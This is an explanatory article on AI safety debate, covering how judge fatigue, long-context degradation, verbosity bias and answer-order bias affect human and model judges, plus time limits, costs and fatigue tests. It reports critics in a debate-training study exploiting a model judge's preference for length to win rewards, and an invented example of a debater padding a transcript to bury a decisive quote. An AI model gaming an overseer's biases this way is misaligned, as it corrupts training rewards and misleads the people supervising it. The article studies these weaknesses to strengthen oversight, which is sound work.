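# Judge fatigue, long-context degradation and verbosity bias in AI debate judging

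## How AI debates are judged and why transcript length matters

AI safety debate is a way of supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not easily answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, defend opposing answers. A judge who knows less than either of them reads the transcript of their arguments and picks an answer. The judge may be a person or a language model, often a weaker one than the debaters. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of techniques that aim to keep supervision accurate as AI systems grow more capable than the people who check them.

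### The game and its use in training

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the scheme. Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can settle. If it holds, an opponent can expose a debater who defends a falsehood, and honesty becomes the winning strategy.

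"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters recommending a holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange gives the judge the deciding fact, even if the judge had never thought about passports.

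When debate is used to train a model, the judge's verdict determines the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model play two roles, writing solutions to mathematics problems and criticising them. A weaker model judged each exchange by voting eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards did not depend on the correct answer, so training pushed both roles towards whatever persuaded the judge. In early runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. With word limits, debate kept the judge accurate for longer than training without a critic did.

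Human judges are open to the same kind of influence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 participants debates about detective stories. They had altered some of the debates to give one side a rhetorical device, such as needless jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. Taken together, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

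### Consultancy and the QuALITY task

Researchers usually test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, where an expert may mislead the rater and nobody objects.

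Much of the evidence comes from one reading task, QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!). The debaters can read a science fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but the judge can't. The experimenters choose questions that most readers get wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all readers get right with unlimited time. For each question, they keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters may quote the story, and software marks the quotes that match it exactly, so the judge knows that neither side made those up.

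Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters and found that human judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters instead. Human judges chose correctly in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, while a GPT-4-Turbo judge did so in 76% and 54%. Without a transcript, human accuracy was 60% and the model's was 48%.

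Debate's advantage is less certain when the judge already has the material. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but when no text was hidden from a weaker judge, it did little or no better than letting that judge answer alone. Much of debate's benefit on QuALITY therefore probably comes from giving the judge evidence from the hidden text, and transcript length limits how much evidence debaters can present.

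In one variant of debate, one model proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on code and logic puzzles with five pairings of debater and judge. Debate beat consultancy in three pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. In these pairings, the judge also checked the work far less often once the transcript included a critic's text, and summarised the critic's objections instead of testing them.

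### How long a transcript is, and what length buys

Published debate transcripts are short. Sessions in the experiment by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words. Khan and colleagues capped theirs at 900, but they asked each debater for about 100 words in each of three rounds, so many must have been closer to 600. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, 900 to 1,000 words is about 1,200 to 1,300 tokens. Reading that much takes about four minutes at 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult. Liu and colleagues discarded a participant's verdict as too hasty if the reading speed exceeded 400 words a minute, and at that speed the same text takes about two and a half minutes. The underlying story would take over twenty minutes at the ordinary pace, and the human debates revealed 3.5% of it on average.

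For a language model, 1,300 tokens is very little. The GPT-4 version that Michael and colleagues used as a debater in 2023 already accepted 32,000. Short stories are a convenient test case, but debate is meant for harder material. The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues lists long documents and coding agents' logs among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight, and disputes over these may need far longer quotations.

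Longer debates also have a theoretical justification. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a simple checking procedure H applied to a question q. With one statement x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds", a class computer scientists call NP. Adding an opponent's reply y changes the form to "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) holds". Each further statement adds another condition, alternating between "there is" and "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which most theorists believe is much larger than NP.

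The same argument explains why a debate need not be exhaustive. A full case is long because it branches into many sub-arguments, but a debate follows only the branch the two sides most dispute. If a debater gives a false count of the primes below a million, the opponent can name a half of the range where the count is wrong, then a half of that half. After about twenty steps, the two sides disagree about one number, which the judge can check.

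Stopping early is also risky. In the holiday example, a judge who stopped after the passport objection would have sent the traveller to Alaska. But Irving and colleagues worried that a person who can follow only three statements at a time might be able to check each step of a 100-statement debate without understanding the whole. A longer debate can include more of the evidence, but it uses up more of the judge's attention, and its length may sway the judge regardless of its content.

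### Three ways a long transcript can fail

In an invented example of what can go wrong, the question is why a pilot in a story turns back before reaching a moon base. The correct answer is that she has found weapons in the cargo, and the wrong answer is that she is short of fuel. The story contains the line "Fuel was never the trouble; she had enough to make the trip twice."

In the short version, each debater makes two 100-word speeches. The honest debater quotes that line, the software verifies the quote, and the judge picks the cargo. The long version has five rounds and 3,000 words. The honest debater writes 700 of them and quotes the same line in the third round. The opponent writes the other 2,300, about warning lights, orbits and the pilot's earlier worries over the gauge, and this time the judge picks fuel.

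A human judge may miss a quote in a transcript for several reasons. If the judge has already read dozens of transcripts that day and the earlier work caused the lapse, it is judge fatigue, which can be reduced by assigning fewer transcripts. A fresh judge given four minutes for a text that needs twelve might miss the same line for lack of time. Anyone can also overlook a sentence. Published error counts do not separate these causes. Michael and colleagues attributed 38% of the wrong verdicts in human debates (about nine of two dozen) to inattentiveness, meaning that the judge failed to catch a clear argument from the honest side. Khan and colleagues, using a similar category, put the share at 25%. Both experiments used short transcripts, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

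The judge could instead be a language model. A model does not tire, so the thirtieth transcript is no harder than the first if each starts from a clean input. All 3,900 or so tokens fit easily into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Yet its explanation never mentions the quote, and it answers correctly when the experimenter removes the padding from both sides. Long-context degradation is this failure to use a line in the input that the model can use when the input is shorter.

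The remaining possibility is verbosity bias, a tendency in both people and models to favour the longer text beyond what its content merits. The judge notices the quote and even repeats it in the explanation, but gives it too little weight and still prefers fuel because that side "made the more thorough case".

The verdict is "fuel" every time, so identifying the cause requires controlled changes to the transcript or the judging conditions. Padding both sides equally tests whether the judge has trouble using a long transcript, because it adds length without favoring either debater. Padding one side with repetition tests whether the judge prefers the longer side, provided the transcript is short enough for the judge to use in full. Giving the unchanged transcript to a rested reader with ample time tests for fatigue and haste together, and varying one of those conditions at a time separates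 their effects.

### Answer order

Any test of how transcript length affects judging must also control for position bias, or answer-order bias, which is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the transcript. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a change in which of two texts the judge prefers when their order is swapped. Detecting a flip normally requires judging the same pair twice, once in each order.

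Position bias varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed 21 model judges every pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Models that reason at length before answering do better. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found them almost immune on multiple-choice and multi-document questions, though two of three such models in the 21-judge comparison still exceeded 0.05. Recent models can also be biased. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared verdicts on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order of the texts for 908 pairs, and for 794 of those it chose the second text both times.

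None of these three measurements used debates, where the problem may be worse. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that judges often showed more position bias in debate than in the other protocols. A model judge therefore needs testing on the kind of transcript it will judge.

Evidence conflicts on whether human judges show position bias. Khan and colleagues found little of it in their judges. Liu and colleagues found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But they used only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each one, so some of that gap may exist because two of the stories were harder.

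The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each debate twice, with the sides swapped the second time. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% if the correct answer always came first, but its average over both orders would be 50%, no better than chance. For a single debate, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if it is the same in both orders and recording a tie if it is not.

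Judging a debate in both orders doubles the reading, which is most burdensome when transcripts are long and the judges are human. A person's first reading would influence their second, so the second order needs a different reader. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant change in average accuracy from using both orders and concluded that randomising the order is enough. That is reasonable for an average over many debates, but anyone relying on a single verdict still needs both orders, because randomising does not show whether that verdict would have changed in the other order.

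The swap also requires speeches that make sense in either order, so it suits rounds in which both debaters write at the same time. Where a critique answers a solution, or each speech replies to the one before, the alternative is to run a new debate with the speaking order reversed. Swapping also does not correct a bias towards length. A judge who favours longer cases will pick the longer one in both orders, so the two verdicts will agree.

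## Setting time limits and stopping rules for human judges

The cost of human judging is proportional to the time it takes, and adding a second judge to check whether answer order affects the verdict doubles that cost. Anyone planning human judging must decide how many minutes to allow for each verdict and when another round of debate is no longer worth reading.

### What one judgement costs

Khan and colleagues paid their judges $35 an hour and report over 1,000 hours of judging, which allows a rough estimate of the time and cost per judgement. Their ten listed human experiments total 4,314 judgements. If the hours cover all of these and nothing else, one judgement took about 14 minutes and cost about $8. They also give an overall total of 6,476 judgements, which would lower the figures to about 9 minutes and $5.40. Training may explain part of the difference between the two totals, since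 30 recruits each answered 48 practice and selection questions, 1,440 in all, before the main experiments.

Reading 900 words at an ordinary pace takes under four of those 14 minutes. The judges also had to give each answer a probability and explain their choice in writing. In the interactive version, where they could question the debaters, they waited 30 to 60 seconds for each new round but were not measurably more accurate than when they read a finished transcript. The average also includes 480 judgements made without a transcript, many consultancies, and an experiment that compared short arguments with long ones. Fourteen minutes is therefore a cautious starting figure for a three-round debate, to be replaced as soon as a few judges have worked through the real transcripts.

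Recruiting adds a fixed cost. The 1,440 practice and selection judgements would have cost roughly $8,000 to $12,000 at $5.40 to $8 each, and only 21 of the 30 recruits stayed on. Khan and colleagues chose the 21 by how often they agreed with the other recruits and how well they explained their verdicts. This avoided using the correct answers, which nobody would have in a real application.

The alternative is to hire many people for one debate each. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. But that time also had to cover instructions, a practice round and several questionnaires, and they discarded 31 of 400 submissions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and likewise had each of them judge only once, so that one debate could not influence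 the next verdict. A single debate per person also rules out any decline over a working session. However, the experimenter has to pay for the time spent on instructions again with every verdict.

### How many minutes to allow

Verdicts can cost much less if judges work fast. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid online workers 15 cents a task and 40 cents more for a correct answer, or about 41 cents a verdict for someone who is right 65% of the time. Their 194 workers chose between two answers to a QuALITY question. When a worker started the clock, a story of about 5,000 words appeared, along with, in the full version of the task, one argument for each answer and up to three supporting extracts per argument. After 90 seconds the text disappeared, and the worker had another 30 seconds to answer.

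Parrish and colleagues chose the 90-second limit by trial. Their pilot began with a 60-second limit, and several people complained that they could not finish the arguments. Raising the limit to 90 seconds for half the questions improved accuracy only slightly, and raising it to 120 in the next round did little more. The gains were clearest among workers who had only the story to search, and judges who read arguments benefited least. Because the longer limits came later, practice should also have improved accuracy under them, so the extra time itself probably helped even less.

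Ninety seconds is still very short, because reading two arguments and five extracts at maximum length would take about that long at 240 words a minute, leaving no time for the story. Yet the median judge who saw arguments answered after 57 seconds, so most did not use all the time they had. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate, although slow and fast workers may differ in other ways.

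The arguments did not improve workers' accuracy. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the story and extracts, and 72% with the story, extracts and arguments.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a counter-argument to each side and gave judges far more time. This time the experimenters first ran a pilot to measure how long people needed. Judges read the arguments and extracts with no time limit and gave a verdict, read the counter-arguments and gave another, and then saw the story for up to five minutes. Among the 16 most accurate of the 32 judges, these steps took a median of 73, 56 and 117 seconds.

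Parrish and colleagues based their time limit on the upper quartile, the time within which three-quarters of judgements were complete, rather than the median, which would have cut off half. They added the upper quartile for the first arguments (101 seconds) to the one for the story (195 seconds) and allowed five minutes per judgement in the main experiment. Even with this much time, the arguments did not improve accuracy. Judges who saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72% of the time, wrong 21% and undecided 7%, compared with 75%, 18% and 8% for those who saw extracts alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

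Time may still matter despite these two null results. The first experiment compared only limits between one and two minutes, and the second used a single limit. Judges in both experiments could also search the story themselves. Michael and colleagues, who later got much better results by hiding the story from judges, suspected that the earlier judges had learned more from skimming it than from the debaters. If the arguments were of little use, extra time to read them could not have helped much.

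The method behind the five-minute limit is more useful than the number. A 3,000-word transcript takes over twelve minutes to read once, so a judge given only five would have to skim most of it. The pilot should use people like the eventual judges, since experts may be much faster than novices. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment on court paperwork in which inexperienced participants got ten minutes per case, based on pilot averages, although court staff typically spent about four.

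The experimenter must also decide what happens when time runs out. The court experiment marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, which pushes slow reviewers towards accepting a case. Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study counted a missing answer as wrong, which lowers measured accuracy but favours neither side. In a debate used for training, recording no verdict is safest, because either default would reward a debater for using up the time.

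Judges can also abstain. In the two-turn study, the first pay scheme made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than about 60% confident, and the second raised that threshold to 75%. Among judges who had read arguments and counter-arguments, the higher threshold cut wrong verdicts from 21% to 13% but raised undecided ones from 7% to 22%. The accuracy of the remaining verdicts did not change significantly. Paying judges to abstain is therefore useful where a wrong verdict does more harm than a missing one, but the budget must then cover the unanswered questions.

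### Putting a price on another round

A clock limits how long a judge can spend, but it does not say whether the next round is worth reading. Michael and colleagues left that decision to the judge and charged for each continuation. They scored every judge by the rule

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the true answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the charge, a judge who is certain and right scores 0, and one who gives both answers 50% scores −1. Giving the true answer 80% scores −0.32, and giving it only 20% scores −2.32. Because confident mistakes are so expensive, judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe. The unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles an even question. The scores did not affect pay: judges earned an hourly wage and competed for a place on a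 leaderboard.

Suppose a well-calibrated judge is 80% sure of an answer. The expected score is 0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32), or −0.722. The judge thinks another round is equally likely to raise that confidence to 90% or lower it to 70%. The expected score would be −0.469 at 90% and −0.881 at 70%, which average −0.675. Another round would therefore raise the expected score by 0.047 bits, just under the 0.05 penalty for holding it, so the judge should stop.

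If the same judge has just asked for a quote that could nearly settle the question, the judge's confidence might move to either 95% or 65%, and the round is worth 0.112 bits, more than twice the penalty for holding it. A round's value depends on how far it could move the judge in either direction, so a judge who expects to hear the same points again should stop, even at 60% confidence.

Michael and colleagues chose a per-round penalty of 0.05 partly because a judge at 90% would benefit from a round that raised confidence by only two points. This underestimates how much a round has to change the judge's confidence, because a judge who could count on a two-point rise should already be at 92%. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, the round has to move a 90% judge by about eight points in either direction to outweigh the penalty.

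The right penalty per round also depends on the project. If a round takes two minutes and the judge earns $35 an hour, the round costs about $1.20. A penalty of 0.05 bits per round then implies that settling a question with 50/50 odds is worth about $23. The penalty should be lower if a wrong verdict would cost much more than that.

Michael and colleagues also compared the probability judges gave the true answer at the start and at the end, to measure how much the judges had learned.

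| Setting | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Human debates were the only setting in which the average judge gained more from reading than they lost to the penalty. In the other settings, the average judge would have scored better by entering 50% at the start and reading nothing. Human debates were also about a third shorter than human consultancies and used 61% as much quoted evidence. However, the 0.09 is an average over whole debates, and the last round before a judge stops may be worth less.

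Judges chose correctly in 78% of the AI debates, even though their average gain was zero. Both can be true because the gain is logarithmic. Moving from 50% to 95% on the right answer gains 0.93 bits, while moving from 50% to 95% on the wrong one loses 3.32. If every judge had ended at 95% for one side or the other, 78% accuracy would have produced an average gain of almost exactly zero. An average near zero can therefore come from useful debates with a few overconfident wrong verdicts, as well as from debates that taught the judges nothing.

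The GPT-4 debaters were nonetheless poor at presenting evidence. 35% of the material they quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. Newer models can do better. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments over three rounds. They asked for at most 100 words per speech to hold the judges' attention. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement. Researchers therefore need to measure the value of a round again for each new debater.

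### Stopping too early

A penalty for continuing discourages judges from reading on for too long, but Michael and colleagues found that stopping too early was the bigger problem. In 25% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict (only about six debates), the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening case. In another 8% (about two debates), the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning.

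The penalty of 0.05 per round was small enough that judges should usually have continued. Michael and colleagues suspected that the effort of judging another round also discouraged them, which the scoring rule had not taken into account. A judge who finds a round tiresome acts as if the penalty were higher than 0.05. Letting the debaters decide when to stop was no better. In early trials, debates ended when both sides agreed to stop, which was often too soon because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case already was.

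Stopping early was less common than inattentiveness, which was the label given to 38% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates and 25% of those in Khan and colleagues' debates. Khan and colleagues also found from the judges' written explanations that 4% of the wrong verdicts came from clicking on the wrong answer by mistake.

One wrong verdict could receive several labels. For example, a judge might have stopped after one round and missed an argument in that round, while the honest debater had left out the best quote. Weak use of evidence by the honest side was the most common label in both experiments, at 46% and 67%, so making judges more attentive would leave many of those errors in place.

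The labels also come only from debates that judges got wrong. If a quarter of the correct verdicts had also followed a single round, stopping early would not be a sign of error, but neither experiment reports that comparison. The labels don't show that length caused a lapse either. Only a controlled comparison of shorter and longer transcripts could establish that.

### Getting more from the same hours

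Michael and colleagues proposed, but did not test, making judges wait for at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind. This would add little reading, since it lengthens only the debates that would otherwise have ended abruptly. Khan and colleagues avoided abrupt endings by fixing every debate at three rounds, and none of the 16 judges who returned a feedback form said they usually decided after the first. A fixed length guarantees each side a reply, but judges must keep reading even when the answer is already clear.

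Screen layout can make a long exchange easier to follow. Michael and colleagues put the debaters' quotes in a panel beside the transcript, in the order they appear in the story. A judge can then see that two quotes come from the same scene, even if the debaters introduced them three rounds apart. All their judges had this panel, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

To stop people skipping ahead, Liu and colleagues showed one speech at a time and set a minimum viewing time for each. The verdict button appeared only after the reader had marked every speech as read. These controls ensured that the text was on the screen but not that people took it in, so the researchers also asked questions about the story afterwards and removed people who failed these questions.

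Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study checked workers' attention as they worked. About one task in ten was a catch trial, an easy question that any careful judge should get right. For workers who saw arguments or extracts, the experimenters made these by attaching text from an unrelated question to the wrong answer. Workers who had seen at least five catch trials in one version of the task and got fewer than 60% right lost access to that version. Only 6% of workers lost access, and the median score on the catch trials was 89%, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the study's poor results. However, catch trials take up about a tenth of the reading that judges can do.

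When time is short, judges probably do best to start with the evidence. In the same study, workers who said they read the extracts were more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Among the judges in Liu and colleagues' study who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Both findings are correlations, and careful people may simply be more likely to look at evidence. Asking each judge to name the quote that decided their verdict would still take only a few seconds, and it would leave a record of what the judge noticed.

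Pooling several judges produced the largest measured improvement. Khan and colleagues had four to eight verdicts on each question and combined them in different ways. The best methods gave more weight to confident judges and raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. One of these methods adds the probabilities the judges gave each answer. If one judge gives A 95% and two others give B 60% and 55%, B wins a simple vote, but A wins under this method because its probabilities sum to 180 (95 + 40 + 45) and B's sum to 120.

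Part of that gain may come from the debates rather than the judges. Khan and colleagues generated a new debate for every judge, even on the same question, so pooling also evened out the debaters' mistakes, and they could not tell how much each effect contributed. If the honest debater leaves out a quote, six judges who read the same transcript will all lack it, so an experimenter who pools judges should give them separately generated debates if possible.

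Carro and colleagues saw a smaller benefit. Weighted voting gave their human judges the highest accuracy of any method, 65% after the debate. But the groups started at 46%, so they gained about 19 percentage points, compared with 16 for single judges.

At $8 a verdict, $1,000 pays for one judge on each of about 125 questions, or six judges on each of about 20. In Khan and colleagues' debates with finished transcripts, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. An experimenter could save money by accepting these and sending only the other 35% of questions to five more judges each. For 100 questions, that means 275 judgements at a cost of $2,200, compared with $4,800 for six judges on every question.

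The mixed plan depends on judges knowing when they are unsure. Khan and colleagues had their judges play a calibration game for an hour or two before the main experiments, and those judges were underconfident in debates. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who reported 95% confidence or more were right only 88% of the time. With judges like these, the plan would accept the most confident verdicts without a second look, and about one in eight of them would be wrong. Sending a random sample of confident verdicts to another judge would reveal the problem before it affected the whole set.

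## Detecting fatigue over a human judge's working session

A judge who reads dozens of debates may do worse on the last ones than on the first. None of the main debate experiments with human judges appears to report accuracy by position in a working session, so the evidence for judge fatigue comes from studies of other kinds of work.

### What the debate experiments recorded

In the experiments of Liu and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, each person judged only one debate. Among the other experiments, Khan and colleagues' came closest to a usable test of fatigue. Their 21 judges gave 953 verdicts in the main experiment, about 45 each, and every judge saw the questions in a different random order, so late questions were no harder on average than early ones. Khan and colleagues compared accuracy between judges, questions and protocols, but not between early and late verdicts.

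Michael and colleagues' data would be harder to use. Their judges worked between February and August and could log in to take a turn at any time, so one debate might stretch over several sittings. The judges also learned the correct answer after each debate and discussed their mistakes in regular feedback sessions, so improvement over the months could hide a decline within a day's work.

### Monitoring, parole and medical decisions

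The oldest evidence comes from monitoring tasks. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Looking for one decisive quote in a padded transcript is a somewhat similar task, but a debate judge sets the pace, can reread, and has an argument to follow. Mackworth's results are therefore a poor guide to how long a judge can work before accuracy falls.

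Maier, Powell and colleagues describe decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (2024). The best-known example is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), in which Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. They argued that tired judges fell back on the easy choice of refusing parole.

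That argument requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the order was not: the board usually tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, tended to come last. Glöckner (2016) showed by simulation that scheduling could produce part of the pattern even if judges did not tire. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will give fewer of them at the end of a session. The parole data also don't record which decisions were correct, so even a real shift towards refusal would not show that the late decisions were worse.

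Other field studies share this weakness. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, but patients who come late in the day may have different illnesses. One of the 23 articles in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* does measure accuracy. It covers 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, whose accuracy fell as they issued more forecasts in a day. Analysts read documents and weigh evidence, as debate judges do, but they can choose which companies to cover first and may leave the ones they know least until last.

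The strongest test found no evidence of decision fatigue. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care. Before seeing the data, the researchers fixed their analysis and predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint.

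The main comparison used the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups drew calls from the same queue in an essentially random order. The tired nurses' odds of choosing their usual rating were 1.07 times those of the fresh nurses, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.20, and the difference in urgency was also tiny. A second comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, gave small differences in the opposite direction. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

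The same records also contain a trend that could easily be mistaken for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute this rise mainly to changes in who calls and which clinics are open.

Nursing calls resemble debate judging in that both require repeated skilled decisions, and the median call lasted 6.6 minutes. But a nurse talks with the patient, can ask questions and follows prompts from decision-support software, while a judge of a finished transcript has to find the weak points alone. Andersson and colleagues also recorded which rating a nurse chose, but not whether it was right. Their result is good evidence against a large, general decline over a working day, but it doesn't rule out that a judge might miss more quotes in the twentieth transcript than in the second.

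### Annotators

Annotators, who label texts for researchers, do work closer in form to judging, though most of the texts are very short. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 92 in the first full batch to 60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Longer runs can be a sign that annotators are labelling without much thought.

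Fatigue is only one possible reading of these figures. The work lasted over two months, and the later batches ran into coursework deadlines and the end of the semester. The students' agreement was 98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 65 on tweets that they labelled more than a day apart, but most of the widely spaced labels came from the later batches, so the two effects are hard to separate. The runs are weak evidence too. Shuffling the final labels at random would give runs averaging about 1.6, because most tweets were either negative or neutral. (In a debate with the two answers in random positions, a careful judge's runs of "A" or "B" should average 2.)

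Speed was a poor warning sign of fatigue. The typical gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of the drop came early, while agreement was still high. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) likewise treats the first 25 or so tweets as a learning phase in which people speed up. It uses only the first 50 tweets from each annotator, partly to avoid fatigue. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) raises the possibility that boredom and fatigue lowered label quality in the second half of a task, but it does not test for either.

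*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) includes a direct check for fatigue. Two annotators marked passages from research papers as annoying or not, in random order and with 80 hidden repeats each. One gave the same label again 61 times and the other 67 times, and the changes into and out of "annoying" were few and roughly balanced. The second annotator used "annoying" more often towards the end, but the rate jumped between two batches labelled on different days and was flat within each. A simple trend line through all the labels would have made this look like gradual drift.

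### Running a session-position test

Testing for fatigue requires a definition of a session. One workable rule is to start a session at a judge's first debate of the day or first debate after a break of at least 15 minutes. Session position is then the number of debates judged since the session began. If transcripts vary in length, the number of words read since the session began is a better measure.

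The experimenter then shuffles the debates separately for each judge. The order should not depend on anything that might affect difficulty, including the debaters, the protocol and the transcript length. If a stronger debater joins the project in the second week, its debates should not all come at the end of the judges' schedules. Sessions should also start at different hours, so that the tenth debate is not always in the late afternoon.

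The software should record when each speech appears and when the judge moves on. Dividing that time by the speech's word count gives seconds per word, which can reveal a judge who still reads the opening speeches but skims the rebuttals. These times are easy to record if the interface shows one speech at a time. A minimum viewing time would hide the fastest skimming, so the software should also flag every speech the judge left as soon as allowed.

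Some debates must have known answers so that the judge's accuracy can be measured. They should look like the rest and be about as hard. A very easy debate reveals when a judge has stopped reading altogether, but a moderately tired judge will still get it right.

Giving a judge the same transcript twice is more awkward, because remembering the first verdict can make the later judgement look better than it is. It is safer to have different judges read the transcript at different points in their sessions, such as one reading it second and another eleventh. If the same judge does reread a transcript, a changed verdict alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because the annotators who labelled passages as annoying changed 16% to 24% of their labels without any clear drift. Fatigue should produce more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

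The analysis is a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a correct verdict as a sum of influences:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × position + *c* × experience + judge + question.

Here *p* is the probability that the verdict is correct, position is the debate's number within the session, and experience is the total number of debates the person has ever judged. The judge term accounts for differences in skill between judges, and the question term accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. A negative *b* means that accuracy falls as the session goes on. Michael and colleagues fitted a similar model with judge effects to compare debate with consultancy, so anyone who has the timestamps could add position with little extra work.

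### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose judges are right 88% of the time early in a session (the accuracy Khan and colleagues found in debates) and 83% of the time late in it. The odds of a correct verdict would fall from 7.3 to 4.9, an odds ratio of 1.5, which is the effect size Andersson and colleagues designed their study to detect.

For the usual standard (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall), the number of judgements needed in each group is

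*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.05² ≈ 775.

The test therefore needs about 1,550 judgements, half from early in a session and half from late. At roughly 14 minutes and $8 each, estimated from Khan and colleagues' figures, these would take about 360 hours and cost about $12,400. Their main experiment included only about 480 debate verdicts; the rest were for consultancies. Split evenly between early and late, those 480 would have had about a one-in-three chance of revealing a five-point fall, so a null result would be weak evidence that there was no such fall.

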